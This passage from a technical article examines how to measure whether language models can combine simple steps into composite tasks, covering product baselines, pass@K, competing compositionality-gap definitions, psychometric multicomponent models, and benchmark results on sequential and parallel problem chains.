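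If c is 0.9, b is 0.8 and m is 0.05 on both branches, the expected score is 0.72 + 0.005 = 0.725. A model that ignores the condition and guesses between two equally frequent branches gets 0.4 + 0.025 = 0.425. A model that always takes the same branch also gets 0.425, scoring 0.8 on half of the items and 0.05 on the other half. A model can therefore get 0.425 without reading the condition, so that score is not evidence of partial success at following conditions.

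The benchmark's design can make this problem worse. If 80% of the items belong to one branch, a model that always takes that branch scores 0.65, while a model that evaluates the condition correctly nine times in ten scores only slightly higher, at 0.725. Yes-or-no answers have a similar effect because they raise the chance of a coincidental match to about 0.5. With balanced branches, the model that evaluates the condition is then expected to score 0.77, and one that guesses is expected to score 0.65.

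A difference in difficulty between branches can also shift the baseline. Suppose the success rate is 0.95 on one branch task and 0.65 on the other. With equal numbers of items, the expected score is still 0.725, but it rises to 0.81 if 80% of the items belong to the easier branch.

The formula can also be used to estimate how often a model chose the correct branch. If a model scores 0.6 with b at 0.8 and m at 0.05, it must have chosen correctly about 73% of the time, provided it does the branch tasks as well within the composite as it does alone. A researcher can compare this figure with the model's accuracy on the condition alone. That accuracy should be measured on the whole condition, because multiplying the accuracies of its steps may give too low a figure. For example, a model that counts five vowels instead of three will still correctly decide that the number is odd.

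### Why several attempts break the product rule

When a benchmark allows K attempts, multiplying the pass@K scores of the parts gives too high an estimate for the composite. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model solves each of two parts half the time and gets two attempts. The pass@2 score for each part is 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. But a single attempt at the composite has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375.

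Two attempts at two such parts are like four coin flips, which have 16 equally likely outcomes. In nine of them, the model solves each part at least once. But in two of those nine, one attempt solves only the first part and the other solves only the second, so neither completes the composite. The model therefore completes the composite at least once in seven of the 16 outcomes, a probability of 0.4375.

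Liu and colleagues prove the general inequality for parts with success rates a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, and two or more attempts:

```
1 − (1 − a × b)^K  <  [1 − (1 − a)^K] × [1 − (1 − b)^K]
```

The proof assumes that each part has the same success rate inside the composite as alone, and that successes are independent within and between attempts. When two parts have very low success rates, the true composite score over K attempts is only about 1/K of the product of their pass@K scores. With success rates of 1% each and ten attempts, the composite score is 0.1%, while the product is 0.9%. As Liu and colleagues note, any unreliable solver with independent errors would show the same shortfall, not just a language model.

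The correct order is to multiply the primitives' success rates for one attempt, then calculate the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, and only then average across composites. If half the composites have a success rate of 1 and the other half 0.36, as in the like-with-like pairing above, the average pass@2 score is 0.80. Averaging the success rates first, to 0.68, gives a pass@2 score of 0.90, which is too high.

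Retries also help little with long chains if the model has to start again each time. At 99% accuracy per step, a model needs five attempts to have a 99% chance of completing a 50-step chain at least once, and about 700 attempts for a 500-step chain.

### Three calculations of the gap

Researchers use the term "compositionality gap" for several different calculations. Press and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), where they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions that required two facts, such as when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died. Their gap is the share of questions a model got wrong among those whose parts it answered correctly on their own. According to Hosseini and colleagues' summary, this gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models grew. In 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick made the same calculation for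 newer models and a wider range of tasks, and found that the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion.

Hosseini and colleagues subtract the product baseline from the composite score, so a negative result means the model did worse than expected. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the composite score from joint stand-alone success, so a shortfall is positive. Its results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, show how the three calculations differ. The test had 180 two-part questions. When the parts were asked separately, the model got 93.9% of the first parts right, 96.1% of the second parts, and both parts of 90.0% of the questions. It got 73.3% of the composites right.

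| Calculation | Formula | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | share of composites failed, among those with both parts solved | between 18.5% and 29.6% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | composite score minus product of part scores | 73.3 − 90.2 = −16.9 points |
| Alazraki and colleagues | joint stand-alone success minus composite score | 90.0 − 73.3 = 16.7 points |

The published totals give only a range for the measure used by Press and colleagues. The model solved both parts of 162 questions and failed 48 composites, but the totals don't show how many of those failures were among the 162. If all 48 were, the measure is 48/162, or 29.6%. The lowest possible value is 30/162, or 18.5%, which assumes the model failed all 18 composites that had an unsolved part. In the larger models that Alazraki and colleagues tested, both parts were right in 83% of failed composites on average.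 If that also held for Llama 3.3 70B, the measure would be about 25%. Calculating it exactly requires the results for each question.

The two subtractions almost agree here because joint stand-alone success, 90.0%, is close to the product, 90.2%. They can also give results with opposite signs. Alazraki and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 8B on 125 factual questions from Bamboogle, a benchmark by Press and colleagues. When asked each part separately, the model got 63.2% of the opening parts and 45.6% of the second parts right, which gives a product of 28.8%. But it got both parts right for 42.4% of the questions, because it tended to solve or fail both parts of a question together. Its composite score was 36.8%, which is 8.0 points above the product and 5.6 points below joint stand-alone success. Joint stand-alone success is the better baseline here because it accounts for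 the uneven difficulty of the questions.

The measure used by Press and colleagues has a different weakness. It can show a gap for a model that combines parts perfectly but whose answers vary between attempts. Suppose such a model solves each part 80% of the time, so it completes 64% of two-part composites. If a researcher tests each part once and selects the composites whose parts were both right, the model will still fail 36% of them, because solving a part once doesn't guarantee solving it again. The measure would show a gap of 36%, while both subtractions would show zero.

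A stricter selection, such as keeping only composites whose parts the model solves ten times in a row, reduces this problem. A part that the model solves 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of passing that test. The failures that remain are the model's residual composition failures, and they are better evidence that it has trouble combining steps.

Other definitions are in use. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes Press and colleagues' gap as the drop in accuracy from single-step to multi-step questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the composite score is 21.7 points below the average part score. About five of those points are expected because the model has to get two parts right.

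Zhang and colleagues compare the logarithm of each composite's accuracy with its expected value, the sum of the logarithms of its parts' accuracies. They add up the absolute differences and divide by the total absolute size of the expected values. A model that follows the product rule exactly gets 0. Because the differences are absolute, the measure doesn't show whether a model did better or worse than expected. For example, if the expected accuracy is 0.56, results of 0.50 and 0.63 count as almost equal deviations. Random variation also raises the measure, since errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

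Hosseini and colleagues also break their gap down. They compare how often a model solves a question alone with how often it solves that question in the composite after getting the earlier one right. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 90% of the time alone, which gives a baseline of 0.81. In the composite, it solves the first question 85% of the time and, when it does, solves the second 80% of the time. Its composite score is 0.68, 13 points below the baseline. The drop on the first question accounts for 4.5 of those points and the drop on the second for 8.5. This breakdown is only approximate evidence of where the model has difficulty, because questions that follow a correct answer may be easier than average.

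### An earlier answer from psychometrics

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, faced the same problem decades before language models. In 1980 Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, introduced the multicomponent latent trait model, which treats a test question as a composite of mental tasks, or components. The model multiplies the chances of succeeding at each component to get the chance of answering the question correctly.

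Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, describe how Whitely applied it to verbal analogies. People first answered ordinary analogy questions. Later, they did two smaller tasks made from the same questions. In one, they saw an analogy without the answer options and had to state its rule. In the other, they received a correct rule and had to choose the right option. Like a benchmark designer, Whitely could then compare success on the whole question with success on its parts.

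The model gives each person an ability on every component, and each question a difficulty on every component. The chance of success on a component depends on the difference between the two:

```
chance of success = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))
```

A person has a 50% chance of solving part of an analogy if their ability equals its difficulty, and about an 80% chance if their ability is 1.4 units higher. Multiplying these chances, someone with a 50% chance on one part and an 80% chance on the other should solve the whole question 40% of the time. Because the model predicts each person's result on each question separately, it accounts for uneven difficulty, which a product of average scores does not.

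Embretson and Yang contrast this with models that add up a person's abilities, so that great strength in one can make up for weakness in another. They argue that such models don't suit tasks in which later stages depend on earlier ones. Being good at comparing answer options won't help someone who has found the wrong rule for an analogy.

The model can also include two numbers that connect the parts to the whole. One, called *a*, is the chance that a person solves the whole question after passing all the components. The other, *g*, is the chance of solving the whole question after failing at least one component. If J is the share of cases in which all the components are right, then:

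```
composite score = a × J + g × (1 − J)
```

The gap that Press and colleagues measure is 1 − *a*. The range for Llama 3.3 70B also follows from the formula. With a composite score of 73.3% and J at 90%, *a* is about 81.5% if *g* is 0 and about 70.4% if *g* is 1. Subtracting these values from 100% gives the two ends of the earlier range, 18.5% and 29.6%. Either the coincidental match in a conditional task or a repaired mistake can raise *g* above zero.

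To estimate *a* and *g*, we only need to count how often each combination of results occurs. When the two components and the whole question are each marked right or wrong, there are eight combinations. If a benchmark published these eight counts for every model, readers could calculate all three gaps.

The psychometric model depends on a theory of what the components are, and the theory may be wrong. In *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, Embretson and Yang discuss a study of synonym questions that supported a theory with two components, thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it fits, with the first mattering far more to success. In principle, researchers could fit the same kind of model to benchmark results by treating each language model as a test-taker. The original version requires every question to have the same components, which isn't true of many benchmarks,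 but Embretson and Yang extend it to tests in which the components vary from question to question.

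## Sequential composition

To count the vowels in "banana" and double the result, a model needs more than the ability to count and double. It also has to remember the 3, use it correctly in the next step, and switch from reading letters to doing arithmetic. In a long chain, it has to do this dozens or thousands of times without error. Any of these demands can lower a composite score, and researchers have designed chains that separate some of them.

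### Pairs of school maths questions

In October 2024, Hosseini and colleagues published Compositional GSM, the set of linked question pairs mentioned earlier. Its 1,200 pairs come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An X in the second question stands for the answer to the first. For example, the first question might be how many eggs fit in four rows of six, and the second might be how many eggs Maria has left if she starts with X and uses nine.

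The number originally in the second question rarely equals the first answer, so the researchers replaced it and computed the new solution with code. A replacement can produce nonsense, such as a family with 40 children. To catch such cases, they generated 16 solutions to each changed question with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked the question by hand if fewer than four agreed with the code.

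GPT-4o scored about 1 point below the product baseline, while Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, scored about 37 points below. The gaps were generally larger for small, cheap models and for models specialised in mathematics.

Part of the gap arises on the first question, before models have to pass a value along. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this drop, described earlier, to distraction by the extra text. The rest of the gap comes from the second question, which models often failed even after they had found X.

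If a model had memorised the GSM8K test questions during training, it would score higher on the originals than on the versions with changed numbers, and the composites would look unfairly hard. Most models scored about the same on both versions, so leaked questions don't explain the large gaps.

### Chains of competition problems

Chains of two school questions were already too easy to reveal much about the best models of 2024. *R-Horizon* (2025) tests 25 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It uses longer chains of harder problems, with up to 16 from MATH500, a set of competition questions, or up to five from the AIME, a difficult American contest for high-school students.

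The links work differently from those in Compositional GSM. If one problem has the answer a and the next needs the number m, the prompt includes an instruction to add m − a to the model's answer. In one example, the first answer is 809 and the next problem involves a 4-hour walk, so the instruction is to subtract 805. Every problem keeps its original numbers, so its original solution still holds. Before using a number as a link, the researchers had a language model check that the problem can't be solved without it.

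A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The last column below shows the single-problem score raised to the power of the chain length, a rough baseline that ignores differences in difficulty between problems.

| Model | Problems | Single problems | Chain length | Chains | Rough baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 29.2% | 67% |
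| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 69.2% | 72% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 11.8% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 0% | 35% |

The researchers' own baseline multiplies the success rates of the particular problems in each chain. The models they compared with it also scored below it, and the gap widened as the chains got longer.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking did almost as well as the baseline on the 2024 contest and far worse on the 2025 contest, even though its scores on single problems were nearly the same. A general inability to chain problems does not easily explain this difference. One possible reason is that the 2024 problems had been public for longer. A few awkward problems could also have caused it, since only 28 from each contest were suitable for linking.

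Few of the errors came from converting one answer into the next input. Models far more often made a mistake within one of the problems or stopped before answering all of them. They also devoted more of their reasoning to the early problems than to the later ones, and in more than half the problems they never checked their work on earlier problems.

The links do seem to matter, however. R1-Qwen-7B scored much better on the same kind of problems in a plain list than in linked chains, though still below the baseline. Under all-or-nothing grading, inherited mistakes can't explain this difference. The few conversion errors may account for some of it. A problem may also be harder to read when a placeholder replaces a number.

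Restoring the original numbers can let models answer a problem without solving the earlier ones. Models often got the last problem right after getting an earlier one wrong, which should almost never happen if they calculate the missing number from the chain. A model that has memorised the problem about the walk can give its answer, 204, without knowing that the missing number is 4. The researchers suspect that such memorisation explains these results. Guessing could also contribute. Another problem in the same example mentions a 13th root of unity other than a missing number, and anyone who knows the topic will guess that the number is 1. Compositional GSM avoids much of this by changing the numbers, but this requires checking every new question.

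### Chains in which every step is easy

A model can fail a chain of competition problems because it chose a bad plan or lacked some knowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only has to execute. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. The plan is supplied as one word per turn. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

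The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that many failures, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

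Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately and in combination to find the source of the mistakes. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers without adding them, and at adding two numbers without keeping a total. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a total of numbers that appeared directly in the prompt, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to lie in updating a running total while doing something else. However, a running total typically reaches several hundred after 100 turns, so the addition test is a fair comparison only if it includes numbers of that size.

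*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found a similar weakness by adding blocks of extra text to a long task. A counter that the model had to carry from step to step stayed correct in all 20 runs without the extra text and went wrong in all 20 runs with it. Errors in processing individual items hardly changed, at 0.8% of steps without the extra text and 0.6% with it, so a benchmark that tested only the individual steps would have missed the problem.

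### Does the error rate rise along the chain?

Scores can fall as chains get longer even if each step stays equally reliable. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a constant success rate of 99% per step brings the chance of a flawless run below one half at 69 steps. To claim that chaining itself causes errors, a researcher has to show that steps fail more often in the chain than alone, or more often late in the chain than early.

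The score at one chain length can't show which of these is happening. Suppose one model has a 2% error rate at every step, and a second model has an error rate that rises evenly from 1% at step 1 to 3% at step 50. Both will complete about 36% of 50-step chains, but the first will complete 82% of ten-step chains and the second 89%.

Even scores at several lengths can mislead, because a longer task may be harder from the first step. *seqBench* (2025) reports that models made their first mistake earlier when the problem was longer. A mistake at step 5 was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. Position can't explain this difference. The distraction that Hosseini and colleagues found in two-question prompts may be a small version of the same effect. To separate the effect of total length from that of position, a researcher has to compare the same step in short and long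 chains, and also early and late steps within chains of one length.

Calculating the share of flawless runs also requires the hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has had no mistakes so far. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. But the first mistake usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Many of the later errors may therefore be consequences of an earlier one, and those don't reduce the number of flawless runs because the runs they occur in already contain a mistake.

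The hazard can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose half the chains in a benchmark are easy, with a 1% error rate per step, and half are hard, with 10%. The average hazard is 5.5% at step 1. By step 20 most of the hard chains have already failed, so the average over the surviving chains is only 2.3%. The model seems to improve at later steps, although its error rate on each type of chain is constant. A rising hazard is therefore good evidence that steps become less reliable, unless the later steps are harder, but a flat or falling hazard may hide the same decline.

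Sinha and colleagues avoided these problems with an intervention. Every turn in their task is equally hard by design, but accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, they wrote artificial conversation histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With error-free histories, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone has some effect. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 stayed nearly perfect. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy for all these models, and more mistakes lowered it further.

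The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found related behaviour in seven open models on multiple-choice science questions. When the conversation already contained a wrong answer, more than 75% of the models' own wrong answers repeated it.

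Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the reasoning from earlier turns doesn't stay in the conversation, and the models seemed to work out each turn without consulting their old answers. For models without this mode, showing only the most recent turns also helped. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

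Results on more realistic tasks are less consistent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant error rate would predict 0.758⁴, or 33%. The average over all ten models was 76% on short tasks, 51% on long ones, where the same calculation predicts 34%, and 52% on very long ones. The second comparison is rough because it averages models of different strength, but it doesn't suggest that errors generally compound faster than expected. Agents can notice and repair their mistakes, and a task that takes four times as long needn't contain four times as many chances to fail.

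One finding from those tests resembles the seqBench result. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that errors lead to further errors, but it could equally be that longer tasks are harder from the start or have bigger first subtasks.

When errors cluster, a designer can sometimes exploit the pattern. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that handles each step in separate model calls and chooses among the answers by vote. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with around one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the system discards overlong answers. Its success shows that a model with ordinary error rates can be part of a reliable chain, but not that the model could manage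 the chain alone, because the surrounding program carries the values from one step to the next.

### When the order of steps matters

The steps in some chains can run in any order, but the order affects the result. For example, one step might remove email addresses and another might reject any text shorter than 500 characters. A 520-character text that includes 40 characters of email addresses passes if the length check comes first and fails if it comes last.

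*CDR-Bench* contains 3,462 tasks of this kind, built from 29 text-cleaning operations. Some operations rewrite a text, and others, called filters, keep or discard it. The table gives results from June 2026 for rewriting operations, with the models' reasoning modes turned off. A task counts as solved if at least one of three wordings of the instructions produces output that matches the correct text except for small differences in spacing.

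| Model | One operation | Several operations, order not tested | Several operations, order matters | Both orders solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3% | 22.7% | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.6% | 22.3% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 29.6% | 25.6% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 23.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |

The product baseline suggests that composition is not the bottleneck the researchers infer from the drop in scores between one operation and several. GPT-5.4 succeeded at 30% of single operations, so it should complete only about 9% of two-step recipes, but it completed 23% of recipes with two or more steps. The likeliest reason is that the single tasks contain a different mix of operations and texts, and there are only 132 of them against 497 recipes. The single-task scores are therefore a poor baseline for the recipes.

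The effect of order is more convincing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score dropped by 19 points when the order mattered. Its outputs were rarely exact, though they were about as close to the correct text as before (41% on a measure of partial progress, compared with 44%). Some of the drop could reflect the choice of texts, since the benchmark keeps only those on which the two orders give different results. The wrong answers provide more direct evidence, and suggest that the models often followed a familiar routine instead of the instructions. The researchers took 1,208 failures by three models on tasks with a reversed order, and compared each output with the correct results for both orders. The output was closer to the result of the usual order in 59% of cases, and to the result of the requested order in 39%.

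Filters were much harder when they came later in a recipe. GPT-5.4 solved 62% of tasks with the filter at the start, 25% with it in the middle and 15% with it at the end. It solved 88% of tasks that consisted of a single filter, so it can usually apply the rule to a text it is given. After several rewriting steps, it has to apply the rule to a text it hasn't written down.

These three figures exaggerate the effect, however. When a filter at the start rejects a text, the correct output is the original text, so the model only has to copy it, whereas with a filter at the end, the model must first carry out all the rewriting steps exactly. The benchmark sets its filters to reject about half of the texts overall, so this shortcut is common.

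To help models keep track of the intermediate text, one prompt asked them to name the versions that mattered and say which operation applied to which version. This raised the share of filter tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved in every position from 4% to 12%, and GPT-5.4's share from 9% to 13%. Turning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning mode raised its score on individual filter tasks by about 20 points, but helped much less when the rewriting operations themselves were reordered.

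### Results for newer models

The strongest models have closed some of the older gaps. GPT-4o had almost no gap on pairs of school questions in 2024. On the running-total task, reasoning has increased the number of steps models can complete from a few to hundreds or thousands. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were evenly spread, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Addition makes the task easier, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups.

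Newer models still struggle with harder chains. *LongCoT* consists of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem requires a network of dependent steps, chosen so that frontier models can do each step individually. At the benchmark's release, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. The designers attribute the failures to the length of the reasoning, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. They may be right, but the low scores alone don't show that these models become less accurate as they go along, because a model with a constant 99.77% success rate per step would also solve only 10% of 1,000-step problems.

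Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSequences* has 250 questions about sequences of numbers. GPT-5 leads the archived leaderboard with 77.6%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 with 71.6%, although a 6-point difference on 250 questions could be chance. The published sample question asks the model to take the integers from 7 to 362, keep those whose base-10 logarithm is less than 3, and count the perfect squares. All of these integers are below 1,000, so their logarithms are all less than 3, and a model that skips the middle step will still get the correct answer, 17.

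Neither set of scores includes models from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The October 2026 scores of GPT-5.6-Sol on chains of Java methods, given earlier, are more recent. Snorkel AI also lists results for OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks on which Claude Opus 5 has the highest score, 44%. Strong models still fail long tasks quite often, but without scores for the same steps done alone, it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from chaining.

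## Parallel composition

Counting the vowels in "banana" and adding 7 to 5 are independent tasks, because neither requires the other's answer. If a model can do each one alone but does worse when one prompt contains both, the cause must be doing them together. The text of one task may interfere with the other. The model also has to divide its reasoning between the tasks and keep track of which ones it has answered.

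A final step that merges the answers adds a dependency. If the model wrongly counts four vowels, the sum will be wrong too, whereas a question about which result is larger would hide the mistake. The mathematics tests described below have no such step, which makes it easier to see how the tasks affect each other.

### Several questions in one prompt

*REST* (Pan, Pei et al., 2025) built parallel tasks from seven existing benchmarks and tested 34 models on them, mostly open reasoning models. Each prompt contains numbered questions, with an instruction to answer them one by one.

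A program makes three-question prompts by taking questions 1, 2 and 3, then 2, 3 and 4, then 3, 4 and 5, and so on, wrapping round to the start at the end of the list. Each question appears once in each position, so its position can't make it look unusually hard or easy. However, its neighbours hardly vary. Question 5, for example, always follows question 4 unless it comes first in the prompt.

The score is the share of individual answers that are right, so the baseline is the model's score on single questions. These are the scores on the 2024 AIME:

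| Model | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 76.7% | 65.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| o4-mini | 73.3% | 62.5% | 53.9% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.9% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 48.5% | 41.9% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 54.2% | 35.0% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 5.8% |

Putting several questions in one prompt can reduce accuracy much less when the questions are easier. R1-Qwen-32B answered 95.5% of GSM8K's grade-school math questions correctly with one question per prompt, and 95.4% with twelve. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B scored 93% and 95% with one question per prompt, but 49% and 85% with nine.

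Question difficulty doesn't explain every drop in accuracy. Nemotron-Nano-8B got more than 90% of single questions right on both GSM8K and MATH500. With nine questions in a prompt, it still got 82% on MATH500, but only 35% on the easier GSM8K. A failure to keep track of the questions, such as stopping before answering them all, could produce this result.

When Pan and colleagues raised the limit on reply length for R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B from 32,000 tokens, the limit used for reasoning models, to 128,000, the scores hardly changed. The limit therefore seems to explain little of the drop in scores on prompts with several questions. How the answers are extracted explains slightly more. R1-Qwen-7B's average score on MATH500 prompts with several questions rose from 67% to 71% when a language model, rather than fixed rules, extracted the answers.

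The errors differed between models. DeepSeek-R1 mostly made reasoning mistakes or skipped questions, and often concentrated on the first question. In Light-R1-7B, a much smaller model, endless repetition and cut-off replies made up about 49% of the errors, and a higher token limit would do little to fix the repetition.

Models generally did better on questions near the start of a prompt. They also did better when the questions were ordered from easy to hard than from hard to easy. Pan and colleagues attribute much of this to overthinking. Weaker models such as R1-Qwen-7B spent a large part of their reasoning on the first question, while stronger models reasoned about it only briefly.

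Comparisons between related models support this explanation. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, a model trained to reason concisely, and R1-Qwen-1.5B both scored 83.4% on single MATH500 questions. With nine questions, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scored 67% and R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 22%. Further training without a reward for brevity could instead lower scores on multiple questions. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, a further-trained version of R1-Qwen-7B, scored 2 points higher than the original on single questions but 11 points lower on nine.

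### Shorter reasoning for each question

A second question can shorten a model's reasoning on the first even if the second needs almost no thought. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) added different texts after a question from the MATH dataset and measured how much each one shortened the model's reasoning on that question.

| Text added after the question | R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
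|---|---|---|
| A statement | 15% | 9% |
| An empty question placeholder | 17% | 15% |
| A concise instruction | 23% | 25% |
| "1+1=?" | 43% | 49% |
| A hard question | 49% | 46% |

If the models were saving effort for the second question, a hard one should have had a much larger effect than "1+1=?". The researchers suggest instead that a prompt with several questions makes shorter continuations more likely, without any planning by the model. With eight questions, the reduction reached 67% for R1-Qwen-7B and 63% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Accuracy fell gradually as they added questions, and more steeply for R1-Qwen-7B.

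The shorter reasoning isn't necessarily what causes the errors. Deng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking prompts with three questions, selected the shortest correct solutions, and trained the same model to produce them when given each question alone. On MATH500, the trained model used 60% fewer tokens and was as accurate as before (96.0%, up from 95.6%). On the harder AIME 2025, it used a third fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, at least on the easier problems. But the researchers trained only on correct solutions, so the result doesn't show that the average shortened solution is as good as a full-length one.

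These findings can be consistent with the overthinking that Pan and colleagues observed in R1-Qwen-7B, since a model can halve its reasoning on the first question and still leave too little for the rest. The problems also differed, as Pan and colleagues counted tokens on AIME questions, which need much longer solutions.

### Should the effort add up?

Zhang and colleagues propose that an ideal reasoning model would not shorten its reasoning in this way. They start from the hypothesis that reasoning effort should be proportional to the smallest number of elementary steps a problem requires. Two independent problems have no steps in common, so the effort they require together should be the sum of what they require separately, apart from a small overhead:

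```
C(A and B) ≈ C(A) + C(B)
```

Here C is the average number of reasoning tokens. If a model uses 3,000 tokens on one problem and 2,000 on another, it should use about 5,000 when given both together.

To test this, the researchers built LoRe-Compo, the set of 250 problem pairs mentioned earlier, which uses each of the 500 problems in MATH500 once. Ten models made eight attempts at every problem and every pair. The researchers then calculated each model's departure from the rule:

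```
departure = sum of |C(A and B) − (C(A) + C(B))|  /  sum of (C(A) + C(B))
```

The departures ranged from 0.32 for Phi-4-mini to 0.53 for R1-Qwen-1.5B. If every pair had an expected total of 5,000 tokens, a departure of 0.32 would mean an average error of 1,600 tokens. Some of the departure is sampling error. If the length of a solution varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 40%, a model that followed the rule perfectly would still show a departure of about 0.1.

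The formula ignores the direction of each miss, but it still gives an upper bound on how much shorter the reasoning was. R1-Qwen-7B had a departure of 0.34, so its reasoning on the pairs was at most 34% shorter in total than its reasoning on the separate problems. Deng and colleagues found a reduction of nearly half for the same model. Their problems and prompts were different, and reasoning on the second problem in a pair may also shrink less than reasoning on the first.

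Accuracy departed further from the product rule, with shortfalls ranging from 0.69 to 2.37 across models on the measure described earlier. If the rule implied that a model should solve both problems in a pair 56% of the time, a shortfall of 0.69 would lower that to 37%, and a shortfall of 2.37 would lower it to 14%.

It isn't obvious that a model should use as many tokens on a pair of problems as on the two separately. A model that wastes tokens on single problems may do better to use fewer on a pair, and Deng and colleagues' training results suggest that such waste is common. Zhang and colleagues defend their proposal with their own training experiment. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem and each pair in a training set. From the correct solutions, a program chose those in which the length for the pair was closest to the combined length for its two problems.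 The researchers then trained four smaller models on the chosen solutions.

In R1-Qwen-1.5B, this training reduced the departure in effort from 0.53 to 0.31 and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same source raised the score only to 49.3%. For the other three models, choosing solutions by length was 1.2 to 2.6 points better than choosing at random. The choice of solutions clearly matters, but the gain may come from shorter solutions rather than from additive effort itself. If solutions to pairs tend to be short, selecting for matching lengths will also favour short solutions to single problems, which have an advantage in tests that cut replies off at 10,240 tokens.

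### Reusing an answer that the next problem doesn't need

If two problems are independent, a system can keep an answer to the first and retry only the second, which avoids the penalty on repeated full attempts described earlier. Liu and colleagues tried this on the LoRe-Compo pairs. A model wrote several answers to the first problem, a program kept some of them, and the model then attempted the second problem once for each answer kept. The pair counted as a success if any of these attempts solved the second problem, even if every answer to the first was wrong.

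The researchers compared three prompts for the second problem. These are the average results for four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters:

| What the prompt includes from the first problem | Second problem solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% |
| The answer | 57.2% |
| The reasoning and the answer | 58.3% |

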